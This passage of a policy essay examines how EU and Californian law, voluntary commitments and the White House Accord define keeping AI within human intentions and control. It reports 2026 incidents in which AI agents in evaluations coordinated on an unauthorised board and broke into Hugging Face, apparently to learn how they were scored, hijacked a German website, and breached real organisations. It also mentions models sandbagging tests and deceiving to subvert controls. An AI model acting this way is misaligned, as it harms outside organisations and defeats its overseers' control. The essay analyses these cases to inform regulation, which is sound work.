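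An obvious solution is to rank the parties. The law sets the outer limit, the developer may narrow it, the deploying organisation may narrow it further, and the user gives instructions within what remains. This resolves the ransom and airline cases, but it still lets developers override lawful requests for their own reasons. In early 2024, Google's Gemini portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple, though it drew couples of other races. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but said it had not meant to produce these results, so the model departed from both its users' intentions and Google's.

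People also rarely form an intention about everything an agent might do. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight has probably not considered whether the agent may open a false account to get a discount. A legal text can handle this better if it refers to authorised scope, meaning the tasks, accounts and computer systems that the principal has permitted and had the right to permit. The right to permit matters because the man in the first example cannot authorise anyone to enter his competitor's database. Authorisation can leave a written record, whereas a court has to infer intention. However, a narrow scope makes an agent less useful, since the principal must foresee what the task will require.

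### Capabilities that nobody chose

The demand to keep AI capabilities within what humans intend combines a limit on what a system can do with a limit on what it does. Legislators cannot pursue both in the same way, because training can produce capabilities that nobody chose. For example, a model that learns to repair software also gets better at finding errors that an attacker could exploit, even if nobody at the company intended this.

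Researchers disagree about how suddenly such capabilities appear. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which smaller models barely beat chance and larger ones did far better. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the apparent jump came from the scoring method, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides gradual improvement.

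Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same independent chance p of succeeding at each. It completes the task with probability p¹⁰, which is about 11% at p = 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. The danger usually lies in the completed task, so a capability can become dangerous quickly even when the underlying skill improves slowly. Evaluators who measure single steps would see this steady progress and have a better chance of anticipating the danger than those who look only at completed tasks.

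Because AI capabilities can arise unexpectedly, a law cannot usefully forbid them from arising, but it can require developers to look for dangerous ones and to stop training or withhold the model if they find any. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary 2025 document that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, sets out in detail how to look for them. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points, which they may define by the amount of computation used or the stage of development. Their testers must try at least as hard to bring out a capability as criminals seeking to misuse the model would, and must reduce the chance that the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

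An order to stop may come late, because a developer that tests for a capability only every few weeks may not find it until the model has had it for some time. Stopping also leaves the capability in the model's parameter file, which the developer then has to guard or delete. Developers commonly respond to a dangerous capability by training the model to refuse certain requests. This changes how the model tends to behave, but may leave the capability largely intact for anyone who can undo the refusal training.

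A law that limits AI to what its developers intend would not restrict capabilities that developers want. A company may deliberately build a model that is excellent at finding security flaws, because defenders will pay for it. Such a law would even allow a developer to build a system more capable than any human at everything, provided the developer intended to. A legislature that wants to restrict capabilities has to specify which ones it will not accept, whatever the developer intends. Human intentions are a more useful standard for behaviour, where a law can require an agent to stay within its authorised scope.

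### What the legal texts cover

European and Californian legislators have already had to put these ideas into words.

| Text | Key wording | Whose intention or control counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(12) | "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" | The provider's, as its documents describe it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | The people who oversee the system in use |
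| EU AI Act, recital 110 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Humans in general |
| California's SB 53 | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | The developer's or the user's |

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider, usually the developer, specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Inspectors can compare these documents with what the system does, which makes the definition easier to apply than a general appeal to human intent. It suits a product with one job, such as software that ranks job applicants. But the provider of a general-purpose agent may advertise help with almost any task on a computer, and then hardly anything falls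 outside the agent's purpose. The definition also lets the provider choose the standard by which inspectors will judge the system. The Act partly compensates by also covering reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider cannot ignore a predictable use merely because the manual leaves it out.

Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and its requirements did not yet apply in 2026. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". An overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. However, the overseer may still not notice a problem in time. The article also does not specify which aims the overseer should enforce, so an employee of a fraudulent lender could effectively oversee a system used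 for fraud.

Recital 110 comes closest to the phrase "within human intentions". The official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, mentions "potential intentional misuse" alongside unintended issues of control. However, recitals explain a law and create no duties by themselves, and this one does not specify whose intent a model should align with.

The recital helps to interpret "systemic risk", the category that triggers additional duties for the most capable models. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the category is so open that developers decide much of its content. He also criticises the Act's separation of models from the systems built with them, because a system that turns a model's risk into actual harm may escape proper oversight if its use is not listed as high-risk. An agent is a system built from a model, with tools and access to other computers,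 so this objection bears directly on authorised scope.

The Code of Practice defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, so applying the definition doesn't require establishing the model's goals. The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A separate list of propensities that may create risk includes "misalignment with human intent" and misalignment with human values as distinct items. The ransom case shows why the drafters needed both, since an AI system can follow its user's intent while disregarding everyone else's rights.

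The same list includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. This definition covers the henchman more directly than any phrase about intent. But the Code treats these propensities as sources of risk for developers to examine and does not prohibit them outright.

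California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, makes control part of its definition of catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Assembly explains that the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. One is evading the control of the developer or user. Another is acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

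This definition is narrower than it may appear. A model that evades its developer's control but does little damage is not a catastrophe under the definition, though it may be evidence that a catastrophe is foreseeable. The clause on crimes does not cover an extortion that a user directs step by step, because a human is supervising. The word "or" in "developer or user" is also ambiguous. If a user persuades a model to ignore the developer's restrictions, the model has arguably evaded the developer's control while remaining under the user's.

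SB 53 separately defines critical safety incidents, which include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if no one is harmed, unless it occurs during a test designed to elicit it.

Legislators can also write rules that do not depend on intention. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices include systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings. Such a rule is based on what the system does to people, so a company cannot escape it by proving that nobody planned the manipulation.

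### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their principals, the people they act for, tell them not to. They start from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which assesses the proposal, emphasises that a human agent remains bound by the law while serving a principal, so the principal should not profit by having the agent harm others. For example, an employee ordered to forge a signature has a duty to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose similar duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of persons.

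An AI agent that must follow the law, and not only obey its user, has a reason to refuse a criminal order. It is also restricted in how it may carry out a lawful one. Suppose a manager asks an agent to lower costs and it starts falsifying safety records. She never intended that, but she may not find out until someone gets hurt. A law-following agent would reject that method even though her instructions didn't forbid it.

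O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a more legitimate constraint than values a company selects, because elected representatives make it, its sources are public, and courts can settle disputes over its meaning. Developers would still need a way to make AI agents follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make agents reliably follow any set of constraints, including their principals' intentions.

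Much law is also vague. An agent can find the statute on theft, but it may struggle to work out what a duty to take reasonable care requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude bribing the judge or hiding evidence, since these affect who wins without making the conduct legal. Courts rarely hear cases about some of the rules that bind governments, so there may be no ruling to predict. An agent that relied on its own legal reasoning instead might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them.

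A study described in the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues compared how language models and people apply the standard of reasonable care when judging whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most legal scholars favour the reverse. This is encouraging if AI agents should judge as jurors do, but less so if they should do better. Even a small error rate would matter at scale, since agents that made a million legal judgements a day with 99.9% accuracy would make 1,000 mistakes daily.

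Strict obedience to the law also has drawbacks, because legislators often write broad rules on the assumption that officials will enforce them selectively. Participants at the workshop gave the example of European data protection law, where agents that automatically complied with every provision could give force to those that authorities rarely enforce. Developers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's literal text or its purpose. No legislature has made that choice for them, although it affects who gains and who loses.

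The agent must also know which country's law to follow. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the countries where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where its actions affect people. Suppose a user asks an agent to publish criticism of a foreign ruler, which may be legal in the user's country but a crime in the ruler's. If the agent obeys every law that might apply, the most repressive government involved decides what it may do.

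Unjust laws raise the same problem within a single country. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, so a perfectly law-following agent would have refused to help. O'Keefe and colleagues rest much of their case on the legitimacy of law in a republic, but the United States was a republic in 1850. They give priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law rather than asking agents to obey every law perfectly, and they do not claim that law should be an agent's only constraint. They also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. This makes the proposal more humane, but someone must then decide which laws an agent may break, and the developers' own values would again influence that decision.

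The case for law-following AI agents is stronger when the alternative is agents that obey any official. A government that wants to imprison its opponents illegally currently needs police officers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI agents replaced them and obeyed every order, that obstacle would disappear. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think it is most important to require law-following agents in government, and would make officials show that an agent follows the law before using it. This would protect citizens from illegal orders, but not from orders that a legislature had first made legal.

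Critics at the workshop feared that legal duties for AI agents would distract from developers, who could blame the machine. An agent has no money to pay a fine and may not mind punishment, so such duties are safer as an addition to human liability than as a replacement for it. Many crimes also require a particular state of mind, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to intend theft. Most participants favoured attributing to AI whatever mental state best explains and predicts its behaviour, without asking whether it has any inner experience. Courts could use this method, but they would need evidence of the agent's earlier actions and reasoning, most of which the developer holds.

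### The incidents of 2026

Whether the access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, stayed within human intentions depends on what was authorised. If a user sends an agent to fetch his own records with his own password, it stays within everyone's intentions. If he sends it to fetch other people's records, it follows his intention but exceeds the public's. "Lawlessness" describes that case well, but definitions based on loss of control fit poorly because he is in control throughout. If an agent enters the portal unasked during another task, it exceeds its user's intention too, and "misalignment with human intent" is accurate. California's definition of catastrophic risk would cover none of these cases unless they revealed a foreseeable risk of harm on a far larger scale.

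The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is better documented. OpenAI was running its agents on a cybersecurity evaluation and had supposedly isolated them from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, which published its investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

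OpenAI was both developer and user here, and the agents went beyond what it intended in both roles. They also acted without Hugging Face's consent, which only Hugging Face could give. Yet their apparent interest in the scoring suggests that they were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, by means it had not authorised. A law that required only that agents pursue their assigned goals might not cover this violation.

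The definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) is of little use in this case because it depends on documents that accompany a product, and the Act largely exempts testing before release. Human oversight under Article 14 would have been difficult even if the article had applied. A person reading one message every ten seconds would need about 194 hours, or more than 24 eight-hour days, to read 70,000 messages. Effective oversight of so many agents would require automatic monitoring and a limit on what the agents can access.

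Whether OpenAI lost control depends on how one reads the Code of Practice. The incident qualifies if loss of control only requires that people cannot reliably direct a model, since OpenAI plainly failed to do so. It does not qualify if people must also be unable to modify the model and shut it down, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents after finding on 20 July that they had probably carried out the attack. The first reading is more sensible for a safety rule, because being able to shut a model down does little good during the week when nobody knows that it is necessary.

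Under SB 53, the conduct looks like both a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and an evasion of the developer's control. But the harm was too small on its own, so a lawyer would have to argue that the incident made a much larger harm foreseeable. A law-following agent would have had a simpler reason to stop, because breaking into another company's computers is a crime however the evaluation is scored.

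Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had authorised its models to attack targets in a test, but had misconfigured the evaluations.

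This makes the disclosure harder to classify than OpenAI's case. If a model took a real organisation for part of the exercise, it may have followed its instructions faithfully. The fault would then lie in the gap between what Anthropic intended and what it had set up, and "misalignment with human intent" would wrongly blame the model. If the model recognised that the target was real and continued, the phrase would fit. "Evading the control" of the developer would also describe the second situation much better than the first.

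The three organisations suffered a breach in either case. Even an agent designed to obey the law could have made the mistake, because it might not have known that the target's owner had not agreed to the test. A rule for the developer would cover both situations without requiring anyone to examine the model's reasoning. It could require a company to confirm, before a cybersecurity test, that the model can reach only systems the company owns or has permission to test.

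## Why binding law and not developers' own commitments

A developer could promise to check, before every cybersecurity test, that its models can reach only systems it has permission to attack. Premise 3 is that such promises are not enough. Its defenders give four reasons: the harm often falls on outsiders, the developer holds most of the information, competition penalises careful companies, and developers can withdraw their promises.

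### Why a company may do too little

Companies tend to spend too little on preventing external costs, which are costs that fall on someone outside a transaction. A bank that dislikes how an AI model treats its customers can renegotiate its contract or change supplier, but Hugging Face could do neither in July, because it was not a party to the test from which OpenAI's agents attacked it.

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $20 million and removes a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. On average, the measure saves the developer only $5 million, so the developer loses $15 million by adopting it. But it saves $55 million when everyone's losses are counted, far more than it costs. Even a developer that isn't reckless would refuse the measure if it considered only its own costs and benefits.

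If courts made the developer pay the other $5 billion, the measure would become worthwhile for the company too. But the victims would first have to learn what had happened and who was responsible. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials knew weeks before the public did and kept quiet. Customers also lack information. If they cannot tell which model is safer, they will not pay more for it, and the developer that spent more on safety cannot earn the money back.

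Developers sometimes do not know how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), an announcement about its safety policy, that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk of misuse is low, but the tests do not establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A law that compels disclosure cannot produce evidence that nobody has collected, but it can require developers to pay for the tests.

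Competition adds to the problem because a careful developer may lose ground to a careless one, as in the race between two developers described earlier. A voluntary commitment does little to change this if the developer can drop it once it becomes a disadvantage.

Governments also change their minds. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes how the president restored, in June 2026, a weaker form of the kind of federal review he had ended 17 months earlier. An executive order is like a company's promise in that one person can cancel it. Repealing a statute requires a public vote in the legislature and releases every competitor at once, so no single developer can gain an advantage by freeing itself.

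### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, 15 leading American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing itself to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that legislators in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

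The policy did change what Anthropic built, so a company can evidently keep a commitment that is not too burdensome. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, believes that without a policy like it, the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how this required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, including those that dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Anthropic reported small breaches of its own rules in 2024, such as finishing one round of evaluations three days late.

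In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place, a promise that might have become much harder to keep. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments about "highly capable" models, roughly those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

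| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every relevant competitor has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
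| Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor | None to delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, but the conditions attached to the others imply it. The temptation to cut corners is also greatest in that situation. A law could cover it if the careless competitor were subject to that law.

Anthropic's main explanation was that overall risk depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited the unclear test results, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND considers that level of security currently impossible.

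Karnofsky gives a somewhat different account, saying he supports the change mainly because the old design had flaws. A company that must stop at a threshold has a reason to conclude it has not reached it. Defending the next generation of models against state-backed attackers might have required pausing for years, which he thought unwise for one company acting alone. He also says he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, binding every developer to the old policy would have imposed its flaws on all of them.

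The retreat was smaller than some headlines suggested. A footnote in the old policy already made an exception for cases where competitors failed to adopt similar safeguards, and the new policy kept every safeguard then in force. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the revision at first but came to view it more positively. They concluded that admitting constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have honoured. They also valued the new risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which can cover models in internal use. But the company still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

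The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a promise. The chief executive and another company officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The episode is weaker evidence that competition forces developers to take unacceptable risks, because Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and its delay of a training run in November shows that it meant this. But outsiders cannot hold the company to a pause that is optional. Williams and Freund reasonably conclude that if collective action is the core problem, Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

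### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Each also agreed to prevent its models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would also assess it. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure managers fixed any problems.

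The Accord goes further than a general promise to be careful, since a board committee that receives a bad audit can no longer plead ignorance. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No court can fine a signatory for ignoring the Accord, and companies that did not sign have no duties under it.

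Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due at the start of February 2027. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set some dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced a process for its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also "aim" to have had a board committee meet to review compliance.

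Oddly, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, an auditor may have little to judge a company against except the company's own intentions. The auditor also depends on the company for the contract, so the evaluation is not strictly independent. A statute could publish the standard, set qualifications for auditors and require them to send their findings to a regulator. The signatories have already accepted the principle of audits, and the Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

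### OpenAI's request for mandatory rules

OpenAI had asked for that kind of legislation three weeks before the Accord. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on the company's behalf that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. The requirements would include common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds alignment evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment, and observes that the package resembles the one the EU had just agreed to cut back.

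Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on independent assessment organisations, AI auditors, companion chatbots for children, and the screening of synthetic gene orders. He called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard that Congress can later adopt. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of these bills, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

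This was at least the second reversal in a short time. When Lehane gave an interview in March 2025, Axios (2025) observed that leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to projecting confidence about growth and beating China. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for regulation again. The company attributes the latest change to a jump in capabilities, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face had given it another reason to reconsider.

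OpenAI may also have other motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer a company that looks responsible and faces predictable rules. With a binding law, it would not have to choose between being careful and keeping up with rivals. It might also prefer one federal law to many state laws, especially if it had helped write the federal one. Critics close to the White House suspect the company of seeking rules that protect its dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane's proposal partly answers them, because he wants the requirements to apply only to the few well-funded developers at the frontier and not to be used to restrict open-weight models.

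Legislators can test a proposed clause by asking whether it would have constrained OpenAI in the past, even though they cannot know what the company's executives privately want. Lehane supports a duty to notify an organisation promptly in writing when a model gets around that organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses or alters its protected systems. That duty would probably have applied to the hijacked German website, which suggests that the proposal has some substance, but it would not have required OpenAI to inform the public.

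### Rules that come too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the best-known difficulty with regulating new technology. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

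Anthropic's experience supports him. In 2023 the company left its safeguards for later generations of models largely undefined, expecting to define them when it knew more. Two and a half years later it found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed, and that people faced with an unreasonable requirement tend to meet its literal terms and neglect its purpose. If a company that knows its own models well could not write durable rules for them, a parliament will struggle to, and will be slower to correct its mistakes.

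Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to watch for signs of error, rather than leave technology alone. The ability to repeal a rule can make it worth adopting. Suppose a rule costs society 1 unit a year for ten years and has a one-in-five chance of being necessary, in which case it prevents a harm of 20 units. The expected benefit is 4 and the cost is 10, so the legislature should reject it. Now suppose that after two years everyone will know whether the rule is necessary, and the legislature will repeal it if it isn't. The expected cost falls to 3.6 (a four-in-five chance of a cost of 2 and a one-in-five chance of a cost of 10), and the rule becomes worthwhile.

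A duty to test models and report incidents fits this approach because it produces knowledge that legislators lack at the start, while a detailed list of forbidden techniques fits it badly. Waiting also has a drawback by Collingridge's own reasoning, because the technology becomes more entrenched in the meantime. The drawback is most serious where nobody can undo a mistake, as when a developer releases the parameters of a dangerous model.

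### Rules that favour the companies they bind

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, makes the classic case for being suspicious of regulation. It argues that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to each large company, so it will pay for lobbyists and lawyers, but the rule costs each member of the public too little for them to organise against it. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

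Compliance costs can help incumbents even when nobody intends it. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a developer with $50 million spends 20%. Exempting small developers solves most of this problem. However, a growing developer would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor, so its duties should increase gradually.

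Companies can also use their influence to weaken a rule. According to PPC Land, a draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days to review frontier models before release. The president postponed signing it after the industry and the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected. The final version allowed 30 days, and the review remained voluntary. This supports Stigler's view that industries shape the rules that govern them.

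A country without a law does not necessarily escape the problem of regulatory capture. Under the Accord, the six companies meet regularly to set standards themselves, with even less need to persuade anyone else. Lehane concedes that frontier developers now largely write their own rules for frontier risks. The risk of capture is therefore a reason for legislators to publish companies' submissions, pay for their own expertise and prevent developers from choosing their assessors. It does not justify leaving the rules to developers, because the industry would then control them without having to capture a regulator.

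### Lost benefits and national position

Trump raised the concern about national position when he cancelled the signing of the earlier draft in May, saying that the United States was leading China and everybody else and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). A more careful version of the objection also includes the delay to medicines, cheaper services and defensive software while developers wait for permission.

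Some loss of the American lead is unavoidable, because a safety rule has no effect if it never delays, alters or prevents anything, and domestic law does not slow foreign rivals much. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the rule. A 30-day review before release uses up much less of the lead than a halt would, and the developer can keep training its next model during the review. Lehane argues that safeguards also help the United States, because technical superiority is worth little if people and institutions do not trust the technology enough to adopt it. He may be right, but some unsafe products sell very well, and a company that sells AI has an interest in wider adoption.

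### Enforcing the law that already exists

In September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led a call by heads of government for common AI safeguards and for UN members to consider a new global body. The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch replied that politicians had misunderstood the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that people were losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology itself, cash.ch reported. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion and by holding developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

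He has a strong point about enforcement. If a government does not use the powers it already has, companies have little reason to fear new ones. A person who had broken into Hugging Face would have expected a police investigation, and it is reasonable to ask why a company should expect less because its software broke in.

However, computer intrusion laws commonly require that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Prosecutors can prove this against an employee who orders an attack, but not easily against one who set up a test carelessly and did not expect the agents to leave it. Product safety law mainly covers goods that a company supplies to others, but the models in these incidents were being tested internally. Victims could still sue for negligence, but they would need evidence about the developer's precautions, and the developer holds much of that evidence.

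Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company with $100 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit will not make it take the whole risk into account. And compensation cannot reverse a pandemic. Liability works best for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. Rare and enormous harms require rules that apply beforehand.

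Spielkamp mainly objects to a slow new treaty. The European legislation he wants enforced includes the AI Act, which governments wrote because they thought older law had gaps. His argument therefore supports binding law over voluntary commitments, and he disputes only how much more law is needed. A legislature could compromise by adding only a few missing rules, such as a duty to preserve records of an agent's actions and a penalty for recklessly letting an agent break into other people's systems.

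### Power for governments

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate the technology in a few companies and governments. Everyone else would get only limited versions and would find it hard to resist those with full access. On this view, a law meant to prevent catastrophe could make tyranny more likely.

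In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, and that one more ban would add little to it. Treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism. The treaties they want would also forbid governments to build superintelligence. They expect enforcement not to affect ordinary life, but only if governments act before better chips and algorithms make it possible to develop advanced AI on a consumer laptop, perhaps in ten years.

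This answers Howard better for a total ban than for licensing. Officials enforcing a ban must refuse everyone, including their own armed forces, whereas those who grant licences can favour friendly companies, punish critical ones or demand access to models for surveillance. The danger grows if the law exempts the state's own systems.

Lehane answers that democratically accountable standards, independent verification and transparency would reduce the concentration of power, because private companies now make these decisions. That comparison between officials and companies is fair as long as courts and elections constrain the officials. A legislature can help by setting the criteria for refusal in advance, giving developers a right of appeal and separating the people who test models from those who use them for policing or war. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed requiring government agents to obey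 the law, which addresses a danger that would exist even if private developers faced no regulation.

### Objections that remain under a well-drafted law

Two objections apply to some degree to any effective law. Every rule that changes what developers do sacrifices something, and every rule a state can enforce gives officials some power they could abuse. Neither objection is decisive by itself, since people accept both drawbacks in aviation and medicine, but legislators have to show that the danger justifies them. The objections about ignorance, incumbents and existing law depend much more on how legislators write the law, and a narrow, revisable statute that fills identified gaps can answer most of them.

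These remedies can conflict, however. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to let a regulator change technical thresholds quickly, while Stigler's and Howard's concerns are reasons to have fixed rules that neither lobbyists nor officials can bend. One compromise is to put the duties, the penalties and the right of appeal in the statute, let the regulator adjust only the technical thresholds, and require it to publish its reasons for each change. The regulator would then act somewhat more slowly, but still faster than a parliament amending the whole law.

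## How national and European laws constrain AI developers

EU law already divides responsibility in roughly this way. The AI Act sets developers' duties and the maximum penalties, while the European Commission may adjust the technical threshold that determines which models carry the heaviest duties. China and the US states of California, New York and Illinois also have binding rules. Premise 4, that law can change what developers build and release, depends on what these rules require, at what stage, and how heavily they penalize a breach.

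### Who the rules cover

Rules for frontier models need a way to separate them from thousands of ordinary ones. The AI Act does this by training compute, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

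6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 20% above the threshold. With 150 billion parameters and the same data, the total would be 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply. Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the estimate counts only the active ones.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts. Once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, the Act gives it two weeks to notify the European Commission, which can fine it for failing to do so. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable.

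The American state laws set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, so the model in the example would reach only 12% of it. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and would fall under both European and state law. Most duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based.

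### From risk assessment to liability

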